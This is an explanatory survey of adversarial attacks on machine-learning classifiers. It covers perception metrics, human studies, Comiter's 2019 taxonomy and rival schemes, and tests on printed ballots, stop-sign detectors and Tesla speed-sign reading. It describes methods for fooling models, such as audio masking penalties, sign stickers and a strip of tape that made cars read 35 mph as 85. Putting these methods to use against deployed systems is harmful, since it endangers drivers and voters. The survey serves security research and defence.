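The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two pictures, x and y:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)] · [(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is how much its pixels vary, and σₓᵧ is how much the two windows vary together. The constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

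Suppose an attacker alters a flat grey patch of sky in which every pixel has a value of 0.5. Making every pixel brighter by 0.05 gives an SSIM of about 0.995. Raising and lowering alternate pixels by 0.05 in a checkerboard pattern gives about 0.26. Both changes have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but the checkerboard lowers SSIM far more because it adds texture to a smooth surface.

Newer measures compare a neural network's internal responses to the two pictures. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is circular, because one purpose of the measure is to test whether such networks can be trusted with altered pictures.

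*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of altered pictures with 15 measures of how much each picture differs from its original. The best measure rarely reached a correlation above 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and its correlation was near zero for three of the six attacks. Measures that compare whole collections of pictures did worse, and favoured the attack that people found most obvious.

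Measures for sound can draw on better-understood facts about hearing. A loud sound masks quieter sounds close to it in pitch, and continues to do so for a moment after it stops. MP3 files are small partly because the software discards sounds that listeners would not hear for this reason. An attacker can calculate a masking threshold for each band of frequencies in each short stretch of a recording, and add a penalty to the search:

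penalty = sum over bands of max(0, level of the perturbation − masking threshold)

The penalty is zero while the perturbation stays below the threshold everywhere. The attacker can therefore hide a fairly strong perturbation under loud music but hardly any in a pause. Carlini and Wagner's decibel figure does not reflect this difference because it compares only the loudest points of the perturbation and the recording.

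Whether an attacker needs to hide a command so carefully is a separate question. A device may obey a brief noise that people can't understand, or a command hidden in a clean recording. Gilmer and colleagues say that how much less suspicious the hidden command would be depends on where the device is.

### What people notice

Fazlija and colleagues asked people whether they noticed the changes made by six attacks that have no norm budget and that earlier work had presented as imperceptible. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. All six targeted a classifier trained to resist small changes.

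The study used ratings from 346 people. Each saw 50 real and 50 altered pictures in random order and rated them from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible only if the average ratings of real and altered pictures differed by no more than 0.2. They had to show that the ratings were close, because failing to find a difference might only mean that too few people took part.

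| Attack | What it does to a picture | Fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts all the colours | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours some regions | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours objects and background | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Alters edges, mostly in the background | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
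| AdvPP | Sharpens edges and distorts the background | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Generates a new picture resembling the original | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

All six attacks failed by a wide margin. The attack that fooled the classifier most often was also the most obvious, and the least obvious one rarely fooled it. The attacks might have needed smaller changes against an ordinary classifier. The participants had also just practised spotting altered pictures, so they were more alert than someone scrolling through a news feed.

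Studies of small changes show how much the answer depends on the task. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) perturbs photographs of faces to protect them from people who want to teach an image generator to imitate them. Faintness matters here because the owner still wants to share the photographs. Twenty-six volunteers compared the original and altered photographs side by side and could answer "first", "second" or "the same". In another test in the 2026 study of attacks on picture-and-text models, people saw single pictures, half of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean".

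| Task | Size of change | Altered pictures identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original and altered photograph side by side | 4/255 | 35% |
| Original and altered photograph side by side | 8/255 | 61% |
| One picture at a time | 8/255 | 27% |
| One picture at a time | 16/255 | 42% |

Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so the volunteers could hardly see a change of 4/255 even with the original beside it. Most of them could see a change of 8/255. People who saw one picture at a time did much worse, although the two studies also used different pictures and attacks. Redgrave and Czajka likewise report that people almost always missed the smallest changes tested and noticed larger ones more often. They conclude that defences against very small changes deserve more attention because people are least likely to notice those changes.

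A patch can also be faint, although the word usually refers to something conspicuous. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean pictures with patched ones. They identified 94.5% of the patches made by an earlier method but only 4.2% of those designed to blend in.

All these studies test whether people can detect a change. For a non-suspicious attack, it matters more whether the result looks real. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) had 32 people rate the realism of simulated damage, shadows and laser light on traffic signs, using a five-point scale. Content-preserving attacks need a third kind of test, of whether people still recognise the object. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) laid clearly visible geometric masks over pictures, and six people still named the objects correctly more than 93% of the time.

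### Whether small changes mislead people too

The standard rules also assume that a small perturbation fools only the machine. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this by giving people only a brief look at each picture. They computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, after adding to each network a layer that blurs a picture toward its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, which people could see but which did not alter what the picture showed.

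Thirty-eight people viewed pictures on a screen for about 65 milliseconds each. A rapid series of random patterns followed each picture to stop further processing, and participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures. The flipped perturbations had the same size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture, and they almost never fooled the networks.

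| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the perturbations had no effect, about half the people in each group should have done worse on the perturbed images. The comparison with the control is fairer, and it shows a modest effect. In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog". Their choices matched the label the perturbation favoured more often than chance would predict. With unlimited time, people were generally not fooled.

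In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, between 2 and 16 steps. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In one experiment, the researchers altered one copy towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked the same participants which copy looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. The answers depended on the question, so people were not simply choosing the clearer picture.

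At 2 steps, people chose the version the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. A neural network not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is statistically reliable but tiny, and appeared only because participants had to choose between nearly identical pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that small biases could add up if someone altered pictures for a large audience, for example to make a politician look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

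Researchers still dispute how much people and machines share in the way they interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often tell which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and came largely from guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, the agreement fell almost to chance.

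A more serious problem with the standard rules is that they allow some attacks that make the original object hard to recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues found this while investigating why their formulas predicted a limit near 90% on accuracy under attack. Their best classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures wrong under attacks limited to 8/255. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled those attacked pictures. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, for example because a horse now looked like another animal.

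Assuming people would label the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three researchers from one team are a small sample, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a change of 8/255 may do less harm to a larger picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives the finding some informal support, reporting that a lecture audience, given a few labels to choose from, misread two attacked pictures the same way the model had.

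The norm therefore rules out a one-pixel shift that hardly anyone would notice, yet allows changes that turn a picture into one of something else. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks mislead people more easily when they target robust networks. One explanation is that a robust network relies more on the features people use, so an attack has to alter those features to succeed.

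A robust network does not necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers to generate 1,008 images that one classifier confidently labelled one way and another labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the images. Their choices matched each classifier's 48.6–51.3% of the time and the majority choice of the other participants 85.0–86.8% of the time.

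The low figures are partly a result of the design. The two classifiers disagree about every picture, so a person's choice can match only one of them, and the classifiers' average agreement with people has to be about 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A classifier can withstand most small changes and still misclassify pictures that people label consistently, and an attacker who only needs a non-suspicious input can use those pictures.

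## The 2019 classification and its rivals

In August 2019, a year after Gilmer and colleagues asked which attackers need to stay invisible, Comiter published a classification that covered both visible and invisible attacks. Comiter, a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, wrote for politicians, officials and company managers. He argued that nobody can patch the weakness behind these attacks like a bug in ordinary software, because it comes from the way models learn. He wrote that organisations should therefore weigh the risk before adopting an AI system, make attacks harder to carry out, and plan their response. To enforce this, he proposed "AI security compliance" programmes, similar to the security rules for companies that handle card payments. They would be compulsory for government and high-risk private uses and optional for other private uses.

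He explains the weakness with a story from 1944. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies placed inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German analysts studying aerial photographs took them for a real army. The balloons had to look like tanks to fool people, but an attacker trying to fool a model needs only a few marks that disrupt the patterns it has learned.

### Why attackers choose one form over another

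Comiter writes that no two input attacks are alike and sorts them on the principle that "form fits function", meaning that attackers choose the form that suits their situation and aim. Some want to cause damage, for example by making a car ignore a stop sign. Others want to hide something, such as propaganda that a social network would block. An attacker may also want operators to lose faith in a system. If an attack makes a security alarm keep going off for stray cats or swaying trees, the operators may switch it off, and a real intruder can then walk in.

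People who upload forbidden pictures control every pixel and want viewers to see the picture unchanged, so a faint digital change suits them. The change may also go unnoticed, because a filter that misses a picture alerts no one. Comiter reports that Facebook removed 21 million pieces of lewd content in the first quarter of 2018 and that algorithms had flagged 96% of them. A picture that gets past the algorithms therefore has a fair chance of staying up.

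A vandal at a road junction has to make a change large enough for a camera to record, so people can see it too. Comiter expects people to overlook graffiti-like marks, and to notice odd glasses or a strange T-shirt logo without suspecting an attack. If people notice a pattern but suspect nothing, making it smaller may not help the attacker, and Comiter thinks a large pattern that blends into its surroundings can work better.

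Digital attacks are well suited to imperceptible changes because the file reaches the model unaltered, so the attacker does not have to allow for how a camera would change individual pixels. The panda picture is the extreme case, with a perturbation so faint that printing would probably destroy it. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of its sensor or storage.

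A digital attack can be faint but need not be, as Gilmer and colleagues' example of the pirated boxing stream shows. Comiter's own principle supports this, since a pirate's aim differs from that of someone who wants a picture to look untouched. But his two axes record only an attack's form, not its aim. Stickers that make a car miss a stop sign and a patterned banner that sets off false alarms are both perceivable and physical, but a defender would have to prepare for them quite differently.

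### Checking the cases against their sources

Each of Comiter's categories rests on published experiments, and he describes several of them inaccurately.

| Case | Comiter's description | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Tape makes a car see a green light | Stickers made a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45" |
| Panda | Faint noise makes it a "monkey" | The label was "gibbon" |
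| Turtle | The pattern on its shell is imperceivable | Some of the altered objects had noticeable changes |
| Audio | A sound triggered a digital assistant | The researchers fed altered files to a speech recogniser |

The green light is the most serious mistake, because Comiter opens with it. He imagines a terrorist bringing a city's traffic to a standstill for $1.50, with only electrical tape and good walking shoes. The US classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked had labels only for road signs, so it could not classify anything as a traffic light. Its closest output was "Signal Ahead", the label for a sign that warns of traffic lights. That label ranked second, at 18%, for one of the 15 photographs of the sign with graffiti-like stickers.

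A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may also fail to stop, so the scenario could be dangerous even with the wrong label. The bigger problem is that it leaves out the work of computing the stickers' design and placement, although Comiter explains elsewhere that an attacker needs the model, a substitute for it or many attempts. His example uses a single two-inch piece of white tape on the sign's upper corner, while the stop sign in the experiment carried a set of stickers.

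Eykholt and colleagues also expected a car to take a majority vote over several video frames. The car would also need a detector to find the sign, which their experiment did not include. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that when Lu and colleagues tested these attacks on leading detectors in 2017, the attacks failed. Eykholt and colleagues then improved their method and reported that it could fool a detector. By 2019 there was good evidence that stickers could fool sign recognition software, but no evidence that they could stop a city's traffic.

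Calling the gibbon a "monkey" is wrong, since gibbons are apes, but this error matters less because the attack was meant only to stop the classifier from labeling the image "panda", not to produce the name of any particular animal. Comiter shows the same kind of attack on a picture of a bird, which he calls a duck in the caption and a goose in the footnote.

Comiter is less consistent about the turtle, calling its pattern "nearly invisible" in one passage and "imperceivable" in another. Athalye and colleagues kept the change small by measuring colour differences on a scale designed to match human vision, but did not ask people whether they could see it. Comiter also writes that the turtle fooled object detectors from any angle. The target was a classifier, which still recognised the turtle in two of the 100 photographs.

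Ultrasonic commands, however, fit the category of imperceptible physical attacks much better than the patterned turtle does. Comiter mentions in passing, without naming a source, that microphones can pick up sounds too high for people to hear. Such commands had already worked on real devices in 2017.

Comiter cites Carlini and Wagner for audible attacks on digital assistants, but they did not attack an assistant, and their altered recordings stopped working when played aloud. They mentioned two earlier methods that did work through a loudspeaker, "hidden voice commands" and the ultrasonic attack, so Comiter's claim about assistants was true even though he cited the wrong paper for it.

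Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US standards institute in 2025, give the right label for the stop sign. But they make a similar mistake when they write that glasses have caused errors "in high-security settings", although Sharif and colleagues tested their frames on software they had set up themselves.

### Two meanings of "physical"

Comiter's definitions help explain why the audio attack was classed as physical. He first defines format by what carries the attack, either a real object or a digital asset. A few pages later, he defines a physical attack as one whose target exists in the physical world, and gives sound as an example. Speech is a physical event, so an attack on a speech recogniser seems physical under the second definition even if the attacker only edits a file. Yet Comiter also lists music as a digital asset, and some of Carlini and Wagner's files were altered clips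 of classical music.

"Physical" can describe what the target is or where the attacker has access, and researchers disagree about this. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that Kurakin's experiments did not modify physical objects, because the attacker alters a picture file and prints it. Vassilev and colleagues cite the same experiments as attacks that are feasible in the physical world, focusing on the camera that photographs the printout.

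Both meanings give the same answer for a stop sign with stickers on it. The table applies them to harder cases and adds a third test, whether a sensor has to capture the attacker's change.

| Case | What the target is | Where the attacker has access | Must a sensor capture the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot printed from an altered file | Physical: a sheet of paper | Digital: the print file | Yes, a scanner |
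| Image projected onto a road sign | Physical: the sign | Physical: the light that falls on it | Yes, the car's camera |
| Sticker on a camera lens | Physical: the objects in view | Physical: the camera | Yes, the camera itself |
| Altered picture on a screen, photographed by a phone | Digital: the picture | Digital: the picture file | Yes, the phone's camera |
| Altered speech recording sent to a recogniser | Physical, if the target is speech | Digital: the recording | No |

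Suppose a dishonest printer adds faint marks to the file for a ballot, so that the software reading the scanned ballots miscounts votes. The marks must still work after printing and scanning, so the attack has the same difficulties as one that uses a sticker on a sign. But a guard at the polling station cannot prevent it, because the tampering happens earlier, on the printer's computer.

An image projected onto a sign is a physical attack under every test, but it fits poorly with Comiter's description of attackers who alter an object or place something on top of it. The projector doesn't alter the sign, so an inspection after the projection ends will find nothing wrong, whereas stickers remain as evidence.

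*Adversarial camera stickers* presents the lens attack as a way to avoid two drawbacks of altering objects. The attacker has to modify every object they want the model to misclassify, and people who inspect those objects can see the changes. A dotted sticker on the lens leaves the objects unchanged, but the attacker has to reach the camera, which may be harder than reaching a road sign. A defender who checks only the signs will miss the sticker.

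Photographed screens are the least settled case. If the target is the picture, both the target and the attacker's access are digital. But if someone holds up a tablet to a face recognition camera, the attack seems physical because the tablet is the object in front of the lens. In either case, the camera adds glare, blur and ripples caused by the overlap of the screen's and sensor's pixel grids, and these can destroy a faint perturbation.

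The sensor test is the best guide to whether an attack will work, because it identifies the attacks that must remain effective after a sensor captures them. It also doesn't require deciding what the "real" target is. The attacker's access is a better guide to what a defender should protect. The ballot and the stickered sign must both remain effective after capture, but defending against the ballot attack means securing the print file, while defending against the sign attack means looking after the street.

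Comiter's other axis, whether humans can perceive an attack, has a similar gap because he doesn't specify which humans. A driver sees nothing unusual on a sign lit with infrared light, but a person watching the camera's picture may see a reddish tint. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes the dots on its lens sticker as inconspicuous to someone viewing the camera's picture, but a technician cleaning the lens would almost certainly notice them.

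### Earlier and later schemes

Other researchers have classified the same attacks differently. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, dates from a time when the usual targets were spam filters and software that detects intruders on computer networks. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker influences the training data ("causative" attacks) or only probes a finished model ("exploratory" attacks). It also separates targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones, and attacks on integrity, which let something hostile through, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that people can no longer use the system. "Targeted" here refers to which inputs the attacker cares about, not to choosing a particular wrong label.

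Comiter's categories do not address the last of these questions. His attacker who hides propaganda harms integrity, while the one who triggers false alarms harms availability. Barreno and colleagues, in turn, do not distinguish attacks on digital files from attacks on physical objects, a difference that hardly arose for email.

In November 2019, three months after Comiter's report, Microsoft published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, written with researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It separates intentional failures, which an attacker causes, from unintentional ones, such as errors on pictures degraded by blur or fog. It has one entry for perturbation attacks and another for adversarial examples in the physical domain, such as eyewear that fools face recognition. The list also records whether each attack requires breaking the usual rules of access to a computer. This is useful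 to lawyers and security teams because wearing such glasses doesn't break those rules, so a law against hacking may not cover the wearer.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a public catalogue called ATLAS, which grew out of a table of threats that MITRE, Microsoft and others released in 2020. ATLAS follows an attack through its steps, from gathering information about the target to gaining access, preparing hostile inputs and causing harm. It treats access to the physical environment as one of several ways to reach a model. Vassilev and colleagues mention a case from the catalogue in which researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a copy of its model and using what they learned to attack the real system. Comiter would class this as a digital attack, while ATLAS describes it as a sequence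 of steps, including the copying, which a defender might have noticed before any hostile email arrived.

Vassilev and colleagues set out to unify the earlier schemes, and sort attacks on predictive models such as classifiers in four ways:

- **Stage:** the attack takes place during training or after deployment.
- **Goal:** the attacker wants to disrupt the service, make the model err, or extract private information.
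- **Capability:** the attacker controls, for example, the training data, the parameters, the program code or the inputs to the finished model, or can only send queries.
- **Knowledge:** the attack is white-box, gray-box or black-box.

They treat generative models separately and add misuse as a further goal.

Vassilev and colleagues' criteria put the taped stop sign, the turtle, the panda and the celebrity with digital glasses in the same category, though Comiter chose these four examples to show how varied input attacks are. In each case the attacker acts after deployment, wants a wrong answer, controls the input and knows the model.

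Conversely, Comiter groups together some attacks that Vassilev and colleagues separate. For example, two attackers may each add invisible noise to a picture, one using a stolen copy of the model and the other sending the model hundreds of queries. A query limit would hinder the second but not the first, so an operator choosing defences needs the distinction. Elsewhere, Comiter discusses what attackers know, from having the model itself to having only trial and error, but he doesn't use this to define his categories.

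Vassilev and colleagues treat physical attacks as one kind of evasion. They also place them under white-box attacks, which fits the examples they cite but not the whole field, since Zimmer and colleagues designed their infrared patterns from a classifier's scores alone, without its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues note that evasion attacks are often imperceptible, or use an object that seems innocent, but they do not classify attacks by perceptibility. This makes sense for some of the data they cover. People don't normally look through network traffic or financial records, so asking whether a person would notice a change has little meaning. For an attack on such data, the altered program must still run or the altered record must still be possible.

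Their scheme also covers energy-latency attacks, in which someone sends inputs that make a model use far more time or electricity than usual. The answers may all be correct, but other users have to wait. Comiter defines an input attack by its effect on the output, so his table excludes attacks that only slow a system down.

| Scheme | Main question for a defender | Where the taped stop sign belongs |
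|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Does the attacker influence training, and will the harm be missed threats or an unusable system? | Exploratory, targeted, integrity |
| Comiter, 2019 | Could a person notice the change, and is it made to an object or a file? | Perceivable, physical |
| Microsoft, 2019 | Did somebody cause this failure on purpose? | Adversarial example in the physical domain |
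| MITRE ATLAS, from 2020 | At which step could we have stopped the attacker? | A sequence that ends with evading the model |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | When does the attacker act, why, and with what access and knowledge? | Deployment, wrong answer, control of inputs, white-box |

Only Comiter's classification includes the human observer. This helps someone deciding whether guards, drivers or moderators can serve as a defence, but is of little use to an engineer choosing between training methods. The 2025 scheme would suit the engineer better, and ATLAS would better suit an investigator reconstructing an incident.

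### The term "AI attack"

Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, questioned Comiter's term "AI attack" in Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019). He called the work "pretty decent" and the term his "only quibble". Computer security researchers called the subject "adversarial learning", he wrote, so a reader who searched for Comiter's term would find none of the academic literature. For further help he recommended his colleague Alina Oprea, who later co-wrote the 2025 scheme.

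Comiter chose a new name because he wanted policymakers to see these attacks as different from ordinary hacking, which exploits mistakes in code. "Adversarial learning" would have meant nothing to most of them. But the practical problem that Wilson described was real, and it has grown with the literature. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, and gave differences in terminology between communities as one reason for writing their guide. "Input attack" has the same problem, since most of the research that Comiter's readers would need uses the word "evasion".

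## The same attack in a file and through a sensor (2017–2026)

Comiter's format axis separates altered files from altered objects. Several research groups have tested how much that difference matters by running the same attack on a digital picture and then on a printed copy captured by a camera or scanner. Some attacks lost all their effect, and others hardly changed. The result depends largely on how well the attacker can predict what the sensor will record. Distance, angle and light stay almost constant in a scanner but vary for a camera on a moving car or drone.

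### The 2017 dispute about moving cars

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, pointed out that earlier physical tests had photographed each printout once, from close up. A car films a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches, so a pattern might fool its software at one distance, but the car could still recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over its video frames.

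They tested this on YOLO, a widely used object detector. They added much larger perturbations than usual to 100 photographs of stop signs, cropped to the sign. They then printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed the printouts from two distances. The table gives the share of pictures in which YOLO found a stop sign.

| Attack | Cropped file | Printout at 0.5 m | Printout at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
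| None | 11% | 65% | 28% |
| One step | 0% | 57% | 29% |
| Many steps | 0% | 29% | 27% |
| Search for the smallest change | 3% | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 m, YOLO detected attacked signs about as often as unaltered ones, but it detected only 28% of the unaltered ones, so an attack could not lower the rate much. At 0.5 m, where YOLO worked better, the many-step attack cut the detection rate by more than half. An attack did work at 1.5 m when the researchers computed coarser patterns against a sign classifier, which recognized only 7% of the one-step printouts as stop signs, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones.

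They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen. The detector rarely missed the altered signs, though it labelled one a sports ball for two frames.

Lu and colleagues had not designed their patterns to work from many distances. They asked whether anyone could, and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact". One answer was expectation over transformation, the averaging method behind the 3D-printed turtle. Another came in 2018 from Eykholt and colleagues, who reported that stickers hid a stop sign from a detector with a success rate of about 63.5% within 9 m outdoors. Wang, Luo and colleagues later rebuilt that attack and measured a success rate of 61.0% in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023).

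Three of the four sceptics changed their position within months. Their paper *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) described patterns that fooled two standard detectors across video sequences and also worked on physical objects, though they needed large perturbations. The July result therefore holds only for patterns designed without accounting for viewpoint.

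### Ballots before and after printing

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of attacks on files and on printouts. It tests attacks on machine learning models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. Optical scanners can do this, but researchers have proposed machine learning because voters also leave ticks, crosses and stray pen marks. The models were built for research and are not used in any US election.

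The hypothetical attacker knows the model and controls a ballot printer, and adds faint marks to blank bubbles so that the software counts votes nobody cast. Kamal and colleagues think an attacker could realistically know the model because US standards for voting equipment forbid manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary.

They trained four models on greyscale pictures of bubbles, 40 by 50 pixels each. The simplest was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted pixel values. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. CaiT, the largest, is a transformer that processes the picture as a set of small tiles. Each model correctly classified at least 97.8% of unaltered test pictures, including those with ticks and crosses.

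The researchers ran six attacks against each of four models. Three limited the perturbation's ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, and the other three limited how many pixels could change. Each attack had six budgets and started from 1,000 pictures, half of them blank bubbles and half filled, which gave 144,000 examples in total. The researchers printed all of them on an office laser printer and scanned them with a high-quality scanner. A separate network then removed noise from the scans, so the printed results include the effect of this step, which may also have removed some of the attack.

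To decide which changes count as invisible, the researchers showed printed examples to six US election security experts. For each attack and model, each expert chose a level of change that people would not notice. The researchers took the most common choice across all four models as the standard budget for each attack, which was 16/255 for the ℓ∞ attack. The table gives robust accuracy at these budgets for the three attacks that limit a norm.

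| Model | ℓ∞, file | ℓ∞, printed | ℓ1, file | ℓ1, printed | ℓ2, file | ℓ2, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 50.3% |

A score of 50% usually means that the model read every bubble as filled, not that it was guessing. Reading blank bubbles as filled is what the dishonest printer wants the model to do.

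Under the ℓ∞ attack, ResNet-20 misclassified every altered file but classified every printout correctly, while CaiT's accuracy barely changed. An election office that tested only files would have judged ResNet-20 and VGG-16 the weakest of the four models, though they were the strongest on paper. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks did the most damage overall in files, but on paper the ℓ2 attack worked best against the SVM and the ℓ1 attack worked best against the other three models.

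The results are less dramatic across the full range of budgets. This table shows them for the ℓ∞ attack on the two models that differed most.

| Budget | ResNet-20, file | ResNet-20, printed | CaiT, file | CaiT, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 40.4% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 50.1% | 97.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| 32/255 | 0.0% | 98.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
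| 64/255 | 0.0% | 55.6% | 49.2% | 50.0% |

Printed attacks still worked on ResNet-20, but the budget needed to cut its accuracy to around half rose from 4/255 to 64/255. None of the experts had set the limit for that model above 32/255, so they would have expected people to notice an ℓ∞ attack strong enough to work when printed.

CaiT's apparent stability also depends on the budget. At 8/255 the attack had its full effect in the file and almost none on paper. All six experts had set the limit for CaiT at 4/255 or 8/255, so the 54.0% in the first table comes from a stronger attack than any of them considered invisible. The standard ℓ1 budget was 20, but no expert had allowed more than 4 for CaiT, and at 4 its accuracy on paper was 74.6%. The ℓ2 result is the study's best evidence that a pattern can go unnoticed and also survive printing, because four of the six experts had accepted the standard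 budget or a larger one and accuracy on paper still fell to 50.3%.

### Why print quality did not predict success

Whether an attack survives printing may depend on how accurately the printer copies it. Kamal and colleagues measured this accuracy by subtracting each printed perturbation from the digital one. For the ℓ∞ attack, the typical error per pixel was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 16/255, as large as the attack's whole perturbation budget.

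They also measured structural similarity and how far the distribution of pixel values had shifted. None of the three measures corresponded to how well the attacks worked. The attack that changed a single pixel had the smallest typical error and the highest similarity, but it failed against all four models when printed on paper. The ℓ1 attack had a larger error and lower similarity than four of the other five attacks, but it was the most effective against three of the models.

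A printer can reproduce a one-pixel change well, but the change can still be too weak to fool the model. In the digital files, the single-pixel attack left the model's accuracy between 88.9% and 100%.

The ℓ∞ attack shows a deeper problem with measuring error. For a model that adds up weighted pixel values, a printed perturbation moves the score by

w · (δ + e) = w · δ + w · e

where w is the list of weights, δ the digital perturbation and e the printing error. The usual measures describe the size of e, but the attack's success depends on w · e, which also reflects the error's direction.

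A toy model takes 2,000 pixels as input and gives each a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attack that changes every pixel by 0.063 in the most harmful direction moves the score by 0.01 × 0.063 × 2,000, or about 1.26. One printer reproduces the pattern but adds random speckles that typically change each pixel by 0.063. The speckles mostly cancel out, so the score still moves by about 1.2 to 1.3. Another printer drops the faint pattern entirely, so its error cancels the attack (e = −δ) and the score does not move. The typical error per pixel is the same for both printers, but the attack works only with the first.

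The study's figures are also averages over all four models. The single error figure for the ℓ∞ attack covers both the printouts that failed against ResNet-20 and those that succeeded against CaiT, so it cannot explain why the results differed. Kamal and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes an attack or a defence for ballots has to test it by printing and scanning.

### Altered speed signs on real cars

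Cars are harder to test in a laboratory than ballot scanners, and for years nearly all evidence about attacks on road signs came from research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Speed limit signs built without access to the car's model consistently fooled its camera system in real driving conditions.

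The best-known test followed a few months later. The security company McAfee first designed stickers that made its own webcam classifier misread signs, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The stickers fooled the cars almost immediately. The researchers then removed stickers until only a 5 cm or so strip of black tape was left, extending the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The cars read the limit as 85 mph.

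The cars' cruise control could adopt the speed on a sign, so the test car began to accelerate on its own. The testers braked well before it reached 85 mph. The car accelerated this way only with an early version of the feature, and only when the driver double-tapped the lever that switched it on. Bloomberg covered the result on 19 February 2020 in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020).

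Comiter had imagined a single piece of tape on a stop sign six months earlier, and in McAfee's test a single piece of tape misled a real car. The final version drew little on the mathematics of adversarial examples. The tape made a 3 look more like an 8, an idea that doesn't require computing a gradient. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered.

The evidence is also specific to one generation of equipment. In limited testing, McAfee found that a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not make the mistake. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its system handled such cases. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time".

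### Whether a missed sign changes what the car does

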